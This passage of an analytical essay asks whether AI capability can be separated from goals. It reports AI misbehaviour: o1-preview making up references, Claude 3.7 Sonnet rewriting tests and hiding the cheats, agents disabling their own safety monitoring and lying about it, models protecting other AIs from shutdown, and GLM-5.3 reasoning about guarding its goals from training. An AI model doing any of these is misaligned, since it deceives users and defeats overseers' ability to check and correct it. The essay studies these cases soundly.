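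Apollo rated o1-preview's ability on 33 scenarios of this kind as moderate, and GPT-4o's and o1-mini's as weak. OpenAI had also trained o1-mini with RL, so RL alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. o1-preview, the more capable model, was better at scheming, much as it was better at other things.

OpenAI also looked for deception in more ordinary use by having GPT-4o check o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT requests. GPT-4o flagged 0.8% of them. In about half of the flagged cases, o1-preview seemed to know that its answer was false. When a user wanted more references about brownies, for example, it noted that it could not look up web addresses and then made up plausible ones. OpenAI found no case in which the model deliberately deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

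That is some evidence against the model having goals of its own, since a hidden aim pursued across many conversations might well have required deception. But the check covered only single answers, and it relied on the model writing down its real reasons. It would have missed an aim that needed no lies or that only mattered during a long task.

While Anthropic was recording a demonstration of computer use, Claude stopped working on its code and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Nobody had asked for this, and it served no obvious purpose. One detour doesn't show an aim that persists across tasks, and a stray click followed by a few plausible next clicks would look the same. On another occasion Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage, which isn't evidence that it disliked being filmed.

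### Measuring goal pursuit apart from ability

An agent may fail because it can't do a task or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal, and measured it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).

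Suppose a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill should let it reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has, and so outscore a more skilled model that doesn't.

The researchers estimated full ability by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, models had to find the tallest blocks using measurements with random errors, which they could reduce by measuring again. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the tallest blocks was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure more, and went ahead anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.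 GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but lost this advantage when it also had to work out the arrangement.

Models ranked in roughly the same order of goal pursuit across the tasks, and this order did not closely follow how well they performed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Ability and goal pursuit can therefore vary separately, at least to some extent, as defenders of goal-free intelligence would expect. This falls far short of showing that a highly capable system could have no goal pursuit at all. The study measured only the pursuit of goals in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been following a habit from its training, such as keeping answers short, that competed with the task.

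The study provides little evidence about RL for reasoning. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its moves that were not on a best route went towards the key.

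This conflicts with what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, which was that an agent with its goal in plain English would treat keys only as a means. The model's tendency to go for the key was fairly weak, though, and it still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs. The instructions also explained what keys were for, which may have suggested that this one mattered. The behavior looks more like a habit of treating keys as useful than a wish to own them, and a test of one small model in one kind of maze cannot show that the habit extends further.

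Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs to read the model's internal activity. From it, the programs could recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's next several moves. After the model had reasoned, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the immediate next move. The goal was in the prompt, as it had been with AutoGPT, but the model had built its own representation of where the goal was and how to get there.

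Agents that are good at using computers still sometimes take actions that don't help with their task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split over 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals to find out where agents went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Some of the failures were misplaced clicks, and others were actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Apparently a system can become very good at reaching its goals even though some of its actions serve no goal, so an irrelevant action is poor evidence of a hidden aim.

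## 2025 and 2026: Altman's forecast, what followed, and how critics read these systems

In the month that Operator came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Critics with very different views of AI have since quoted this forecast.

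### What "Reflections" can prove

Altman hedged his forecast with "may", put "join the workforce" in inverted commas and spoke only of the first agents, so one agent doing one job would arguably have fulfilled it. Only the claim about companies' output could clearly have turned out false.

In the bolder sentence just before it, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME noted that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a system that answered every question better than any expert but never acted would not count. Fortune (2025) reported that some fans took teasers from OpenAI's staff to mean that the company had already built AGI, and that Altman told them to lower their expectations two weeks after the post.

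Altman still called AI a tool in the same post. He wrote that OpenAI would keep "putting great tools in the hands of people" and that "superintelligent tools" would speed up science. In a post that February, he wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He imagined a software agent that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days but had no big ideas of its own and needed a lot of supervision, and then a million such agents. He also wrote that AGI would be "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". In this picture, people supply the goals and AI does the work. A system that works by itself for two days is an agent even if its maker calls it a tool, but Altman evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions.

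The post is good evidence for the deliberateness claim because it shows what Altman, as head of OpenAI, wanted the company to build. In April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he was already imagining an "AI office worker" that took requests in ordinary language. The post is poor evidence of how well agents would work, since he also had a product to sell.

The success or failure of Altman's forecast is no evidence about whether intelligence can be separated from goals. He did not argue that intelligence needs goals. If agents had taken over every office by December 2025, Chollet could have said that people had given goals to capable tools. If every agent had failed, Yudkowsky could have said that the models were not yet capable enough to be goal-driven.

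### Whether agents joined the workforce

In June 2025, Altman wrote that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that writing code would never be the same, but he did not mention the output of companies.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, said in an October 2025 podcast that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade, according to Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy meant agents that one could hire like an employee or an intern. He thought the existing ones lacked intelligence, could not use computers well enough and did not remember what people told them. Coding agents had been little help on his own project, nanochat, because they kept mistaking its unusual code for the kind they had seen most often. Willison, a programmer, agreed that agents able to replace people were not coming in 2025. But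 he defined an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and very good coding agents of that kind already existed.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, judged in January 2026 that the forecast had failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he recalled that OpenAI's product chief had said ChatGPT would start doing things such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. He described ChatGPT's agent spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He accepted that agents had become impressive at programming but saw nothing similar for other work, and he concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, told him that the underlying technology would never deliver them.

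Newport was mostly right about 2025. Altman had written about companies in general, and that year's agents were not reliable enough to change much outside programming.

By 2026, the broader pessimism was out of date, at least in programming. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The amount of code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. This doesn't mean that useful software increased by the same factor, and an AI company can adopt its own agents more easily than other companies can. Even so, the company's output changed materially, about a year later than Altman suggested. Agents have also improved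 quickly at computer use, one of the gaps that Karpathy expected to take a decade to close, and the best systems now exceed the human score on OSWorld.

The engineers at Anthropic still decide what they want built. Agents can therefore do most of a company's programming with goals that people give them, which fits Altman's February 2025 forecast well. This does not show that agents could do the work without pursuing goals at all.

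### Yudkowsky and Soares: wanting as part of competence

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Altman's sentence in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They cite it, along with similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI, as evidence that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want agents and investors are excited about them. On the same page, they argue that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers would prefer.

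Altman's sentence supports the deliberateness claim but not this by-product claim. Also, the harder companies work to make models act, the less anyone can learn about whether the models would have become driven without that work.

Soares has argued elsewhere that being good at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same property. Suppose an AI has to get a bridge built. The surveyor quits, the price of steel doubles and the ground turns out to be soft. A system that took up a new aim after each setback would never finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep working towards the bridge. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, because he is describing what the system does and not claiming that it feels desire.

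Soares acknowledges that this much is close to true by definition, and defenders of goal-free intelligence can accept it, because an agent can be persistent within each task without having any aim that outlasts it. For example, a taxi driver who gets around every roadblock to reach one passenger's hotel will take the next passenger to the airport with equal determination.

Soares also thinks a system is unlikely to learn to pursue exactly the target its developers intended. This claim is more worrying, though he offers less argument for it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they invented birth control. Training might likewise give an AI aims that only coincided with reward during training. The AI would then use its skill at overcoming obstacles to pursue those aims, and the obstacles would include a person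 trying to switch it off.

The best evidence *If Anyone Builds It* offers for this is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. When it had to write code that would pass certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers, or altered the tests. Users reported that it sometimes hid this from them by moving the cheats to other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted the model to cheat, and hiding the cheats suggests that it had some idea of what the users did want. Training had apparently taught it to make tests pass, which is slightly different from writing working software. That supports the by-product claim. But passing the tests was usually part of the job, and nobody has shown that the model tried to make tests pass when a task gave it no reason to.

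### Boudry: two meanings of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". He thinks the fear of AI taking over depends on using one word for two things: the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of AI systems. Evolved creatures carry their drives from one situation to the next, and those drives are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive. In his view, an AI system has only narrow targets that depend on the context, has no wish to go on existing, and will stay idle indefinitely if nobody asks it anything.

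Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something else is deceiving predators, even if it doesn't know it, because the genes behind the pattern spread when the trick works. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable from a lie, since its future copies do not depend on whether the user believes it. Boudry also draws on Drexler, who points out that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive, and that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly for one job.

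Boudry is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a drive to survive. Humans are only one kind of mind, with a very particular history. Karpathy similarly said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate human writing instead of rerunning evolution. But he also thought developers could and should make models somewhat more animal-like over time.

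Boudry's argument is weakest where he says that these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. Developers choose a language model's data and rewards and then find out what dispositions it has; they don't program those dispositions as one programs a thermostat. Claude's habit of cheating on tests was neither an evolved drive nor a target somebody wrote down, so it fits neither of his two meanings.

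The fact that an AI waits for instructions isn't very reassuring either, since a guided missile also waits until somebody launches it. One reader replied to Boudry that an AI can do damage without malice or ego if it is very competent at pursuing a path its makers failed to think through. Another pointed out that agents were already pursuing goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period was doubling roughly every seven months. Boudry agrees that even an imitation of deceptive people can be worrying, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, since natural selection could eventually give them drives. His argument is strongest against the idea that AI will want power as ambitious humans do, and weaker against the concern that an agent will take a harmful step to finish an ordinary job.

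### Bengio: agency as a dangerous choice

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, agrees with parts of both views. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that high intelligence does not require agency, as Boudry would say, but that current training can produce dangerous goals nobody intended, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say. These claims are consistent because only the second depends on today's methods.

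Bengio thinks unintended goals come both from RL and from imitating text written by people who were pursuing their own goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave the example of models that disobey instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. If he is right, training a model without RL would not be enough to keep it free of goals.

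In September 2026, after several incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, Bengio blamed both sources in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He wrote that such behaviour follows from the path companies have chosen and "is not inevitable".

His alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to be the specific method for building a capable system without goals that defenders of separability have lacked. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025 to build it, explains the design in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The design centres on a predictor that receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true, in this example 0.05.

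Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from developing goals. Developers label most of the training text as things that somebody said, and reserve a separate label for facts such as measurements and proved theorems. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they write it, and does not learn to talk like them. The training signal also never depends on a prediction's consequences. A footballer who wants to be right about the score can predict that his team will lose and then play badly, but the predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for making its predictions come true.

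Before releasing an answer, ordinary software around the predictor asks it to estimate

P(harm if the answer is released) − P(harm if no answer is released),

and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

The obvious objection is that anyone could turn this predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, taking that action and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and treated it as a problem of misuse. By April 2026, Bengio had made building such an agent part of the plan. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that the next step after a non-agentic predictor would be to build one from it with the same kind of safety guarantees.

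Such an agent would look a lot like AutoGPT, and its goals would be readable, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini saw as an advantage. It would also inherit a problem that Bengio discusses. A clever system that searches many possible actions for one the predictor rates as safe may find one the predictor has rated wrongly. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

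### Whether Scientist AI could compete

LawZero has so far produced mostly theory. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to the argument, serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which training does not encourage. The argument rests on assumptions that LawZero still proposes to test by experiment, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *Research* lists papers but no released model, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

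LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant. In July 2026 it announced that the chip company NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and testing core components (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). That is a lot for a nonprofit, but less than Adept, a single agent startup, had raised by April 2023. Critics therefore worry, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, that Scientist AI will arrive too late and cost too much to match the leading models. They also doubt that it would be as technically solid in practice. Bengio answers that the work need not take a decade, because it can reuse most of the data and methods behind existing models.

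Competing directly with agents looks very hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good scientific experiments, which is a fair answer to Gwern's claim that efficient learning needs an agent. But if a person has to run each experiment, Gwern's economic argument still applies, because a laboratory with an agent will run more of them.

The predictor has a better chance as a guardrail that checks the actions other companies' agents propose. A company could then keep its agent and buy the predictor as a safety feature. The predictor's capability still couldn't fall too far behind the agent's, because a much more capable agent could find its mistakes. A useful test of whether intelligence can be separated from goals would be to see if a predictor trained this way can match reasoning models on hard mathematics. Until LawZero or somebody else runs that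 test at scale, Scientist AI remains a serious but undemonstrated proposal for goal-free intelligence.

### Two reports from October 2026

OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

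Soares would expect this from systems that have become good at removing obstacles. Boudry could reply that the agents were still trying to carry out an instruction and had misjudged its limits, and that the denial copied what people write when caught. Bengio would expect both causes to contribute. All of these explanations treat the weakened monitoring as a subgoal or a mistake, so the cases do not show that the agents had goals of their own. Weakening monitoring that was not in the way of their task would be stronger evidence of such goals.

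Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* is harder to explain in this way. Apollo found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers want.

This reasoning looks beyond the current task, which a subgoal normally does not. It also poses a problem for Boudry's account of deception. He says that a deployed model has no stake in its lies because they do not affect what gets copied, but during training a model's behaviour does affect what its successors are like. He could answer that the model was repeating a familiar story, since people have written a great deal about AIs guarding their goals from training. The model also attributed the goals to its developers, which counts in his favour.

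Yudkowsky and Soares would be more struck that nobody asked the model to guard them. Apollo itself warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Occasional reasoning of this kind does not establish that the model has a goal of its own. Imitation would be a much less convincing explanation if the model gave up reward on many unrelated tasks to keep the same aim intact.
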